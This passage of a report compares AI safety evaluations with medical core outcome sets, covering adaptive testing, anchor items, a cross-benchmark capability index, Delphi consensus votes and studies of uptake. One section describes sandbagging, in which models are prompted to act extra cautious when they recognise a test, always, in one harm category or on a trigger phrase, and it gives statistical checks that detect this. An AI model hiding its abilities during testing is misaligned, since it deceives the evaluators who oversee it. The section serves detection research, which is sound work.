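They then tried to shorten the tests with adaptive testing, in which software updates its estimate of the model's level after each answer and picks the next item that is most informative for that estimate. About ten items chosen this way were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with 18–34% less error than ten random items. This cut the number of items by 97–99%, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection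 did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Choosing the items that look best can mislead in the same way as choosing the outcome that looks best. The researchers split the models into two halves and found the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction for extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Anyone who picks a common set of items from a few dozen models' results will need a similar check.

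The study's short tests reproduce the scores of longer tests, which may be poor predictors of safety in real use. The study also covered only single requests and answers. Some tests of long cyberattacks have just ten scenarios, so developers can't expect to shorten them as much.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test might hide an ability or act more safely than usual, which researchers call sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated the safer behavior on HarmBench by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied either to every item, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

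The first check looks for improbable patterns of answers, such as a model failing easy items but passing hard ones. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those that used a trigger. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model resembles one that is stricter. The second check compares the model's level on 40 items with an earlier estimate, and it caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Together, the two checks caught at least 94% of each type of run.

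The second check needs an earlier result from a test in which the model did not hold back, and no such result exists for a model that has held back since its first test. The researchers also note that a model trained to deceive might be harder to catch than one prompted to deceive. But both checks take little effort, and a developer could make the first one possible by publishing whether the model passed each numbered item, without revealing the items.

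### Linking two private tests

Exam boards often repeat some questions across versions of an exam so they can compare students who took different versions. AI developers could use such shared questions, called anchor items, to compare models without showing each other the rest of their tests.

Suppose developers A and B each have a private hacking test, and both add the same three tasks. Each runs its full test on a dozen models and uses item response theory to estimate the tasks' difficulties and the models' abilities. Item response theory leaves the zero point and unit of the scale arbitrary, so the two developers get different difficulty estimates for the three shared tasks.

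| | A's scale | B's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of anchor 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Difficulty of anchor 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Difficulty of anchor 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Level of developer's newest model | 0.5 | 2.5 |

To convert a number from A's scale to B's, a reader doubles it and adds 2. A's newest model has a level of 3 on B's scale, ahead of B's model at 2.5.

Linking results through shared anchor tasks works only if the anchors have the same relative difficulty for both developers' models, which will not be true if one developer has trained its models on them. The private tasks must also draw on the same ability as the anchors. Both developers must run the anchors with the same scoring, budget and safeguard settings, and with harnesses that don't favor one developer's models. Otherwise, the interaction between model and method would carry over into the link.

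Three anchors are too few in practice. If each anchor's difficulty shifts at random between the developers by about 0.5 units on B's scale, the conversion has a standard error of about 0.29 units with three anchors and 0.09 with thirty. With three anchors, the 0.5-unit lead in the example could easily be an error in the conversion, and longer private tests would not reduce that error. More anchors also make it easier to spot one that has become unusually easy for one developer's models.

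The anchors would have to be kept out of training data, and an outside body could run them. NIST has begun something similar on a larger scale. Its program, announced in July 2026, tests models on data developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

If the assumptions hold, developers need much less agreement than a fully shared test would require. They could keep their own tests and add a small common core, which would need separate anchor tasks for each ability, perhaps a few dozen. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 items for each of their three factors, and the total of 75 was under 2% of the full set. The developers would also have to agree on the conditions for the core tasks, but they could change their private tests at any time.

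### One scale for many benchmarks

Models can also link tests, if enough of them have scores on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this overlap to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It applies a formula like the one above to whole benchmarks instead of single items, using only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Most of its authors work at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind funded the work.

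Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The index makes gains on different tests easier to compare. A model that rises from 140 to 150 should gain 20 percentage points on the WeirdML benchmark and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a developer could make the same progress look more than twice as large by reporting only the ARC-AGI result.

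A single number summarizes general ability fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared model rankings across pairs of 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the distances between scores come from modeling assumptions, as with IQ. Rankings and large gaps are safer to use, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, found that its main results kept the same direction when other scales replaced Epoch's.

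The version most relevant to safety, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Some scores were average success rates, some were the share of steps completed, and others counted a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 runs succeeded. The method can handle this mixture because each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, but it can't correct for different ways of measuring the same benchmark. If one developer reports the average of single runs and another reports the best of ten on the same test, the formula will treat the gap in scores as a difference in ability.

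Epoch AI therefore had to check many of the details by hand. It asked Irregular, which makes CyScenarioBench, whether the scores reported by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were comparable, and Irregular confirmed that they were. This gave the index one outside test shared by four developers. Epoch AI had to leave out another result because AISI had not published the average number of steps. In that test, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed. On the finished scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

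Different groups' estimates of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones offer a rough check.

| Source | Open-weight model | Lag on cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the first estimate, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the second. The third follows from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used item response theory and found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's results and shares several benchmarks with CAISI's assessment.

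A combined level can still hide differences that matter. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57.2% to 40.7%) but lower on a set of hacking puzzles (65.6% to 70.5%), although that smaller gap could be chance. A simple average is even cruder. The consultancy Booz Allen averages one score for finding software flaws and another for progress through an attack. If models range from 10 to 90 on one score and from 45 to 55 on the other, the first will almost entirely determine the ranking.

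### Missing results and different abilities

All these methods use only published results. Suppose a model's scores on ten tests of dangerous capabilities average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the lowest five, those five will average about 43%. Item response theory would then place the model too low, and readers could not detect the error from the five scores alone.

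Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report their most favorable scores. It reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable. Outsiders can't do this for a developer's private tests. Meta-analysts have corrections for unpublished studies, but these require many studies and an assumption about why some are missing. Without a register of planned tests, an analyst would have to guess the reason.

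Statistical methods also can't supply what a test didn't measure. CAISI gave 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. The model refused none of another ten tasks, which involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. A developer would report strong safeguards if it ran only the first test and no safeguards if it ran only the second. Anchor items from the first test could not predict the result of the second, and averaging the two results would require deciding how much each kind of refusal matters.

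## How expert groups agree on what must be reported

No statistical method can recover an outcome that nobody measured, so somebody has to decide in advance what every study should measure. Medical researchers do this through a formal process in which they list, rate and discuss possible outcomes. Institutes and companies that test AI models have begun to agree on how to run and describe a test, but they have agreed much less on which results every developer should report.

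### Making a core outcome set

The main guide is still the 2017 handbook by Williamson and colleagues. Kirkham, Davis and colleagues (2017) set out 11 minimum standards in *Core Outcome Set-STAndards for Development*, or COS-STAD. Four concern the scope of the set, three who takes part, and four how the group reaches its decision. New projects such as *Protocol for the development of a paediatric core outcome set for arthrogryposis* (2026), which concerns a rare joint condition in children, follow both the handbook and these standards.

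The scope consists of the disease, the patients, the treatments and the setting in which researchers will use the set. A set for prostate cancer could cover all patients or only those whose cancer hasn't spread, and all treatments or only surgery. Groups often leave the scope vague. For 53% of the 227 sets published by the end of 2014, they didn't specify which treatments the set was for.

The group then lists the outcomes that past trials measured, copying each one word for word so that outsiders can check what happens to it later. Two people independently sort the outcomes under common names. This can shorten the list a lot. Reviewers of weight-loss surgery found 41 different assessments of weight and combined them into a single item for the vote. But past trials measured only what earlier researchers thought worth measuring, so COS-STAD requires the starting list to reflect patients' views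 too. Groups usually get these from interviews or from published studies of patients' experiences.

Participants then rate the outcomes, usually in a Delphi survey, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. They rate every outcome anonymously, typically on a scale where 1–3 means of limited importance, 4–6 means important but not critical, and 7–9 means critical. In the next round, they see a summary of the other ratings next to their own and can change their answers. Most surveys have two or three rounds. Anonymity stops a senior doctor from dominating the discussion, and a survey can reach far more people than a meeting. One survey on surgery for esophageal cancer recruited 185 patients and 126 surgeons and nurses, who rated 67 outcomes in the first round.

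Representatives of each group then meet, often for about half a day, to discuss the results and settle what the survey left open.

The group chooses instruments in a separate step. It works out exactly what each outcome means, searches for existing ways to measure it, checks their quality and agrees on a recommendation. Of the 227 sets, 63% covered only what to measure, not how to measure it.

### A worked vote

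COS-STAD requires the group to define consensus before anyone votes. Otherwise the organizers could look at the ratings and choose a threshold that included the outcomes they favored.

Under a common rule, an outcome enters the set if at least 70% of participants rate it 7–9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1–3. It is left out if at least 70% rate it 1–3 and fewer than 15% rate it 7–9. The group can discuss any other outcome at its meeting. Here is an invented vote by 100 people on four outcomes for arthritis trials.

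| Outcome | Rated 7–9 | Rated 4–6 | Rated 1–3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 88 | 10 | 2 | In |
| Joint damage on X-rays | 74 | 8 | 18 | Undecided |
| Fatigue | 63 | 29 | 8 | Undecided |
| Grip strength | 9 | 18 | 73 | Out |

Joint damage has enough supporters, but 18 people consider it unimportant. The 15% limit keeps a majority from outvoting a minority of that size.

The result for fatigue depends on who was on the panel. Suppose the voters were 80 doctors, 44 of whom (55%) rated fatigue critical, and 20 patients, 19 of whom (95%) did. On a panel of 40 doctors and 40 patients voting in the same proportions, 60 of the 80 (75%) would have rated fatigue critical, and it would have entered the set.

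Organizers can avoid this problem by counting each group separately, but they need a rule for combining the results. If every group has to reach 70%, the doctors' ratings exclude fatigue. If one group is enough, fatigue is included, but so is any other outcome that a single group favors, and the set may become too long to use. The developers of a set of pain outcomes compromised by including an outcome if both patients and clinicians met the 70% and 15% thresholds, or if at least 90% of either group rated it critical. Fatigue would have qualified under that rule because 95% of patients rated it critical.

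### The core set for rheumatoid arthritis

One of the oldest and best-known core sets arose because European and North American researchers used different endpoints in trials of rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Maarten Boers and Peter Tugwell noticed this when they compared the trials, and the difference made the results very hard to combine. As Tugwell, Boers and colleagues (2007) recount in *OMERACT*, the two men helped start a conference in the Dutch city of Maastricht in 1992. Participants filled in a questionnaire beforehand, heard evidence on how well each measure worked, discussed it in small groups and voted electronically. The conference grew into OMERACT, a network that develops outcome measures for diseases of the joints and muscles.

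The World Health Organization and an international league of rheumatology associations ratified the set of outcome measures for rheumatoid arthritis trials in 1994. Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013) list its contents in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*.

| Core outcome | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Tender joints | Joints that hurt when a doctor presses them |
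| Swollen joints | Joints with visible or palpable swelling |
| Pain | The patient's own rating |
| Patient's global assessment | How the patient rates the disease overall |
| Physician's global assessment | How the doctor rates the disease overall |
| Physical disability | Difficulty with everyday activities |
| Acute phase reactants | Blood markers of inflammation |
| Damage on X-rays | Required only in trials that last at least a year |

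The last item is conditional because joint damage develops slowly, so X-rays in a three-month trial would add cost without revealing much. AI evaluators could also make some items conditional, for example by requiring an uplift study only for models that score above a certain level on cheaper tests.

The set specifies domains but not instruments, so two trials could still measure pain as differently as the 21 gabapentin trials did. OMERACT later adopted a filter for choosing instruments. An instrument passes if it measures what it is supposed to measure, can tell apart the situations that matter (such as a patient before and after treatment), and can be used with the time and money researchers have.

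Reaching agreement is slow. Tugwell and colleagues estimated that a new topic could take six years or more, or about 12 months if good data on the instruments already existed. OMERACT had put measures of side effects on the program of every meeting since 1994 and still hadn't settled them in 2007. If AI evaluators took six years to choose an instrument, it would probably be obsolete before they finished.

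### What patients added

No patients took part in the 1992 conference. They joined in 2002 and soon raised fatigue, an outcome the professionals had left out. According to *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness*, studies have found fatigue in between 42% and 90% of people with rheumatoid arthritis, and patients find only pain more bothersome. The core sets had also missed sleep, morning stiffness and the ability to cope.

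To be a usable outcome, fatigue needed adequate scales as well as patients' support. Researchers found 23 scales for it, but only six had enough evidence of validity to pass most of OMERACT's criteria. OMERACT endorsed fatigue in 2006, after further work showed that the scales could detect changes.

Accounts differ on whether the official list then changed. *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT* (Kirwan and de Wit, 2011) says that fatigue joined the core set. Two years later, Kirkham, Boers and colleagues described fatigue as an OMERACT recommendation that neither the American nor the European rheumatology association had ratified. A researcher trying to follow the core set could reasonably have concluded that it included fatigue or that it did not.

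COS-STAD now requires three groups to take part: the researchers who will use the set, health professionals who know the disease, and patients or their representatives. Only 19% of the sets published by the end of 2014 reported that patients took part, but 88% of those in progress in April 2016 did.

Kirwan and de Wit found that invited patients needed pre-conference information, training and encouragement to contribute fully. Even the word "outcome" can be a barrier, so researchers planning a core set for acne asked patients how they decided whether a treatment had worked. In some focus groups, patients were reluctant to discuss sexual health, and professionals had to raise it.

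### How far to trust a vote

A consensus shows what a particular group valued after a particular procedure, and another group might have reached a different result. Researchers have been able to check this in a few cases. Two groups used different methods to make core sets for lupus and got very similar results, although one set had some additional outcomes. Two sets for childhood asthma overlapped but weren't identical. This is fairly good agreement, but experts in one field often know each other. Tugwell and colleagues note that nearly the same people worked on the American, European and OMERACT recommendations for arthritis, so the similarity of those lists is weak evidence that outsiders would agree.

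COS-STAD itself came from a Delphi survey, which Kirkham, Davis and colleagues reported in enough detail to show several weak points. They invited 857 people who were running trials, and the 46 who answered may have been unusually interested in core outcome sets. The final round had 103 people who had developed such sets but only 11 patient representatives. In a group of 11, reaching 70% takes eight votes. If 80% of all patient representatives considered a standard critical, a random group of 11 would still fall short about 16% of the time.

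Only 8 of the 20 proposed standards reached 70% in every group. The project's management group discussed the other 12 and added three, so the organizers' judgment decided more than a quarter of the final standards. They explained their reasons and published the votes, so readers can examine these decisions and disagree with them.

People who drop out between rounds can also make a group seem to agree more than it does. Suppose 66 of 100 participants rate an outcome critical in the first round. Twenty people then leave, 18 of whom had given it a lower rating. If nobody changes their rating, 64 of the remaining 80 (80%) rate it critical, and an outcome that had failed now passes. In the esophageal cancer survey, about one participant in six left between the first two rounds. Organizers can check for this by comparing the first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed, but Williamson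 and colleagues knew of only one study that had done so.

The thresholds are conventions. Some panels have required 75% agreement and others 60% in three groups out of four, usually without justifying the choice. Feedback between rounds also changes the result. In randomized comparisons, participants who saw every group's ratings agreed more across groups afterwards than participants who saw only their own group's. The ratings alone don't show whether they learned something from the other groups or just moved toward the majority.

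Geography is another limit. For 79% of the 227 sets, all the collaborators came from Europe or North America.

Above all, a vote can't establish a fact. Patients could say that fatigue mattered, but only studies could show which scales measured it. Similarly, a panel of AI experts could decide that every developer should report how much a model helps novices with biology, but their votes wouldn't be evidence that a particular benchmark predicts that help.

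### What AI institutes have agreed

The work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a consensus process for AI evaluation. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members met researchers and companies in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) describes eight points of agreement and five open questions.

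The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, match the elicitation to that purpose, and describe the test well enough for others to repeat it. The test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should look for errors, for instance by reading transcripts. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in some than in others. They should report each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

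The open questions are closer to those that people writing a core outcome set would have to settle. Participants discussed which measures evaluators should prioritize when money and time are short, and whether every evaluation needs a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm. They also left open how much to disclose, how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, and how flexible a reporting template should be.

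AISI's account doesn't give a voting rule or show how many participants supported each point, so it is hard to know how firm the agreement is. The US center CAISI hosted the meeting. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), cautiously called the result a "preliminary consensus" and added that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. Delphi surveys use anonymous voting partly to reduce pressures of this kind. The network also doesn't include China, where several leading open-weight models come from.

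### The July 2026 guidance

The network completed its first guidance document at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as support for outside testers. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or an AI model grades the answers.

Its central rule on comparability is that evaluators should always grade all models the same way. They may vary prompts and settings if the goal is to find each model's best performance, but should keep prompts fixed if the goal requires identical conditions.

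This rule makes one evaluator's results comparable with each other, but two evaluators can still choose different grading methods. The International Network leaves the metric and aggregation method to the evaluator, who should choose them to fit the objective and document them. One evaluator could report an average and another a pass@10 score, and both would be following the guidance.

Other parts address problems that have already occurred in practice. Evaluators should check AI graders against human judgments, keep full logs, record whether safeguards were on, and give each test a version number. They should also avoid tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score, because the prompts may then fit those questions unusually well. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported result.

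That split makes the score imprecise when the test is small. If AISI split its suite of 95 hacking puzzles this way, about 24 would be left for the final score. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be 10 percentage points instead of 5. The score would be less biased, but a 15-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

The glossary calls preregistration a best practice and defines it as planning, reviewing and approving the experiments before testers begin work with the model. This would help prevent selective reporting inside an organization. But the definition doesn't mention a public register, so outsiders might still have no plan to compare with the results.

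The guidance leaves out most of the evidence that developers rely on for severe risks. It excludes safeguard tests, tests of models acting as agents, uplift studies, expert assessments of specialized skills, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret its results. Many of its practices would also work for agent tests, which AISI names as a priority for the network's next guidance. For now, it gives developers little help in reporting a simulated network attack, a jailbreak test or a trial with novices.

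### NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

The July guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, the draft that NIST released for comment in January 2026. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, including those for agents. Princeton University objected in its comment that the draft concentrates on what models can do, and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective.

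NIST has since turned to one of the missing areas, uplift studies. On November 24, 2026, it asked for public comment on another draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift researchers need such guidance because their studies have used different comparators, outcomes and even definitions of uplift.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the companies' own account of their methods, describes three approaches. In a relative assessment, the developer checks whether a new model scores lower than or about the same as a model it has already judged safe to release. In a bottleneck assessment, it tests for a specific ability that experts believe most attackers lack, such as practical laboratory skill. In a threat simulation, people or models attempt a long series of steps from an attack, and the developer measures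 how much the model helps.

These categories make it easier to see what kind of argument a developer is making, but they don't make the conclusions comparable. Two companies could each report that a model passed a relative assessment, but if one compared its model with a much more capable older model than the other did, the same result would mean very different levels of risk. Experts at different companies may also disagree about what stops an attacker, so assessments based on bottlenecks have the same problem.

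The Forum based its report mainly on its members' practices and left out safeguard effectiveness, model alignment, monitoring after release and third-party assessments.

| Document | Subject | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego consensus | Principles for testing and reporting | What to prioritize; how fixed a template should be |
| International Network's guidance | Automated tests of language models | Safeguards, agents, uplift, interpretation |
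| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks, including for agents | All other kinds of evaluation |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Assessments of dangerous capabilities | Safeguards, alignment, monitoring, third-party tests |

### Whether a common list exists

None of the four documents in the table lists outcomes that every developer must report. The closest is the Forum's description of what companies typically assess, which is whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks, and whether they can carry out AI research by themselves. Some companies also assess deception. These are domains, and a core set that listed only these would allow as much variety as one that listed only "pain". The description also covers what companies were doing in 2025 and doesn't commit them to continue.

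Canada's AI safety institute has proposed something that looks more like a minimum list. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), the institute asks every evaluator to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Like the STREAM checklist for chemical and biological tests, the list sets a minimum for describing an evaluation, so a developer could satisfy it completely without ever testing for cyberattacks.

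A list of outcomes to report may exist in a framework that the public can't see. The White House announced in August 2026 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Even if the framework specifies outcomes well, outsiders can't use it to compare model reports while it stays secret. NIST's program of tests on hidden data could also produce comparable scores. But NIST warned against reading much into the early results because, PYMNTS reports, the first version has few datasets and tasks.

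AI groups have therefore started with how to measure, whereas most medical groups first agree on what to measure. This order makes sense because advice about logs and error bars stays useful when a test becomes too easy, and such advice doesn't oblige any company to publish an embarrassing result. The Canadian institute also worries that overly rigid standards would encourage gaming or hold back innovation. A core outcome set is only a minimum, so it reduces the risk to innovation, but it may make gaming worse because developers would know exactly which results everyone would compare.

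A panel could start a list by applying the French AI evaluation institute's advice on limited budgets to each candidate outcome. AISI summarizes that advice as asking what decision an evaluation will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. If no plausible score on a test would change whether a developer released a model or strengthened its safeguards, the test probably doesn't belong in a core set, however many companies already run it.

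### Who would take the patients' place

An AI panel could easily find counterparts for two of the groups that COS-STAD requires. Testers at companies, institutes and independent groups would be the researchers who use the set, and biosecurity specialists and people who investigate cyberattacks could take the place of doctors. The counterpart to patients is less obvious.

Medical panels include patients because they live with the disease and notice things that professionals overlook. Members of the public have no comparable experience of the worst AI risks, such as a pandemic that a chatbot helped to cause. They can still say which harms they most want to prevent, but on technical questions they would depend heavily on what the organizers told them.

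For other outcomes, people with relevant experience do exist. Hospital staff who have dealt with a ransomware attack might care more about how long patient records were unavailable than about how many steps of an attack a model completed. Chemists and security researchers know how often safeguards block legitimate work. People who use models in less common languages may find that a safeguard fails in theirs. A panel of only testers could easily leave out false refusals or weak protection in some languages, much as the first arthritis panel left out fatigue.

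Civil society organizations took part in the Seoul meeting, and they could speak for some of these people. But Williamson and colleagues warn that members of patient organizations often differ from other patients in age, income and other respects, and they recommend recruiting through several routes. The same caution applies to advocacy groups with a settled view of AI risk.

The panel would need developers' employees because they know which tests are feasible, but they also have the most to gain from an undemanding list. Medical groups face a similar conflict when the inventor of a rating scale helps to choose the scales. A core set for gout was chosen by a single panel of 26 rheumatologists and three industry representatives, so the rheumatologists' views were bound to prevail. On a panel of 26 developers' employees and three members of the public, the employees' views would prevail instead.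 Counting each group's votes separately would prevent the employees from outvoting the others, but requiring every group to agree would give the employees a veto.

Secrecy would be less of an obstacle to agreeing on what to report than to agreeing on the tests. Participants don't need to see a dangerous protocol or a working jailbreak to decide whether every developer should report how much effort it takes to break its safeguards. Only the smaller group that later chose the tests would need access to that material.

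## Studies of whether agreed standards are used

A core outcome set improves comparisons only if researchers measure the outcomes in it, and few people have checked whether they do. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, searched the papers citing 337 core sets and found studies of uptake for only 17 of the sets (5%). Over half of these studies concerned rheumatic diseases, and none concerned cancer, which has more core sets than any other area of medicine.

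### How many trials measure the full set

The strictest measure of uptake is the share of trials that measured every outcome in the set. The examples in the table come from Hughes and colleagues, except the rows for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, and bronchiectasis, a lung disease. Those two come from *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake* (Shorey, Williamson and Dodd, 2025), which looked at what researchers had entered in trial registers.

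| Disease | Outcomes in the set | Trials checked | Trials with the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 7, plus 1 in trials of a year or more | 143 | 81% |
| Hidradenitis suppurativa | 6 | 19 | 63% |
| Psoriatic arthritis | 6 | 22 | 59% |
| Hip or knee osteoarthritis | 3, plus 1 in trials of a year or more | 382 | 45% |
| Hip fracture | 5 | 311 | 12% |
| Chronic gout | 9 | 30 | 0% |
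| Bronchiectasis | 18 | 24 | 0% |

Low figures are more common than high ones. Hughes and colleagues found estimates of full uptake for 11 sets, and at least one study put uptake at 20% or less for eight of them. Some figures are also imprecise. The 63% for hidradenitis suppurativa is based on only 19 trials and has a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 81%.

Long sets tend to score lower on this measure because a trial must include every outcome to count. If each outcome has a 90% chance of being in a trial, independently of the others, 53% of trials will include all of a six-outcome set but only 15% will include all of an 18-outcome set. Only one of the 24 bronchiectasis trials, however, planned to measure even the set's five priority outcomes. Short sets can also have low uptake. Hughes and colleagues found no relationship between length and uptake, and only 3% of trials measured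 the single outcome in a set for spinal cord injury.

Audits of the same outcome set can also produce different results. One study found that 45% of osteoarthritis trials measured the full set, and another found 14%. The studies covered different treatments and years, but the auditors may also have used different rules for what counts as measuring an outcome.

Two other studies from 2025 calculated the share of a set's outcomes that each trial measured, so partial use counted. *Assessing the uptake of the core outcome set in randomized controlled trials* examined 433 registered trials for coronary artery disease, which has a set of 23 outcomes. Before the set appeared in 2015, the average trial included 11.5% of them, or fewer than three. Later trials included slightly more. The abstract calls this increase "not statistically significant" but reports a p-value of 0.012, which is below the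 usual threshold for significance. Only 41% of the trials listed deaths from any cause, an outcome that most patients would presumably consider important.

*Assessing uptake of the macular degeneration core outcome set in clinical trials* (2025) used an interrupted time series to compare trends before and after the set appeared in 2016. Across 159 trials of treatments for this eye disease, the average share of the set's outcomes that trials measured rose by 0.24 percentage points per month before 2016 and by 0.07 points per month afterwards. Neither trend was clearly different from zero. The set didn't visibly speed up adoption, though a study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

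### Why researchers leave core outcomes out

Many researchers don't know that a core set exists. Hughes and colleagues found only one study, in rheumatoid arthritis, that had asked trialists directly. Most of the trialists who hadn't measured the full set were unaware of it when they designed their trial. Lawlor, MacLennan and colleagues surveyed members of a European research organization for *Core outcome sets in cancer clinical trials* (2025). Of the 710 who answered, half were unfamiliar with core outcome sets and a tenth used an available one. Those who chose not to use one cited the number of outcomes and a lack of time and infrastructure.

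Telling researchers about a core set won't help if they prefer their own measures. Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues (2022) studied trials in five major medical journals and found little use of core sets. In their survey, 68% of respondents named trialists' own preferences as a barrier. An AI developer would have an even stronger reason to keep its own tests, because its engineers have built software around them and using the same tests lets them compare new models with old ones.

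Some core sets were also hard to use. Four of the studies Hughes and colleagues reviewed mentioned a lack of validated measures or of agreement on which measures to use. Shorey and colleagues noted that neither of the sets they studied came with an implementation plan, although the developers of both had cited the COMET handbook, which discusses the need for one.

### Regulators, funders and registers

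The clearest success is the agreed set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis trials. One study found that 60–70% of trials measured the full set in 2009, and later studies found just over 80%. The highest published figure, 82%, slightly overstates use because the study excluded trials with no patient-reported outcomes.

Hughes and colleagues plausibly link the set's uptake to regulators' support. Uptake rose after the FDA endorsed the set in 1996 and the European Medicines Agency did so in 1998. Over 80% of the trials in one later review had commercial funding, and a company that wants approval for a drug has good reason to follow regulators' guidance. A 2019 study found that industry-funded trials were more likely to measure the full set.

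Drug companies had another reason to measure these outcomes. A common headline result in arthritis trials is ACR20, the share of patients who improve by at least 20% in both joint counts and in at least three of the five other core measures. Researchers therefore have to collect most of the core set to report ACR20. A shared headline result for AI models might have a similar effect if developers could calculate it only by running the core tests.

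Regulators' support has not always been enough to get researchers to use a core set. In osteoarthritis, 45% of trials measured the full core set, and that share fell over time, possibly because regulators' recommendations were inconsistent. In the coronary study, industry-sponsored trials were no more likely than others to use the core set, so commercial funding by itself doesn't seem to lead researchers to use one.

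There is less evidence so far that recommendations from funders lead researchers to use core sets. The UK's National Institute for Health Research recommended in one of its programs that applicants consider them. Among applicants who proposed their own trials between 2012 and 2015, 38% searched for a core set. This is evidence that they were aware of core sets, but not that they used them, since an applicant could find a set and ignore it.

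Trial registers have mainly made uptake easier to measure. For rheumatoid arthritis, researchers estimated uptake at 77% from register entries alone and 81% when they also read the results, so the entries were a good guide. Entries also show what researchers are planning now, while a published article reflects choices made years earlier. An AI register could serve the same purpose if developers had to mark which core outcomes they planned to test.

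### What these studies can't show about cause

Trials may measure a core outcome without having been influenced by the core set. In one study, 99% of trials of opioids for chronic pain measured pain, which nearly all of them would have measured without any recommendation. Only 7% measured interpersonal functioning, which researchers are less likely to think of by themselves. Average uptake of a core set could therefore be high even if the set has not changed what trials measure.

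An audit compared rheumatoid arthritis trials from 1986 to 1990, before the current set of outcomes existed, with two earlier sets. At least 91% of the trials already measured five of the ten outcomes in one of the earlier sets. The current set probably formalized some existing practices, which would have made it easier to adopt than a list of unfamiliar measures.

Uptake may have risen after the FDA's endorsement for other reasons. Researchers had more time to hear about the set, and a growing share of trials may have come from large companies that could afford to measure everything in it. To isolate the endorsement's effect, researchers would need to compare uptake with that in a similar disease whose core set was not endorsed. Suppose uptake rises from 40% to 70% in the disease with the endorsed set, and from 40% to 55% in the other. A before-and-after study would attribute 30 percentage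 points to the endorsement, but the comparison suggests only 15. Even that estimate assumes that uptake would have risen equally in both diseases without the endorsement.

Uptake is also weak evidence that the results became comparable. Most of these studies checked only which domains trials measured, so two trials could both count as using a core set even if they measured pain in different ways.

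Anyone who introduces a core set of outcomes for AI evaluations could avoid some of these problems by first recording which outcomes each developer already reports. If they introduced a few outcomes in the first year and others in the second, the later outcomes would serve as a rough control group until then.

### What current rules require of AI developers

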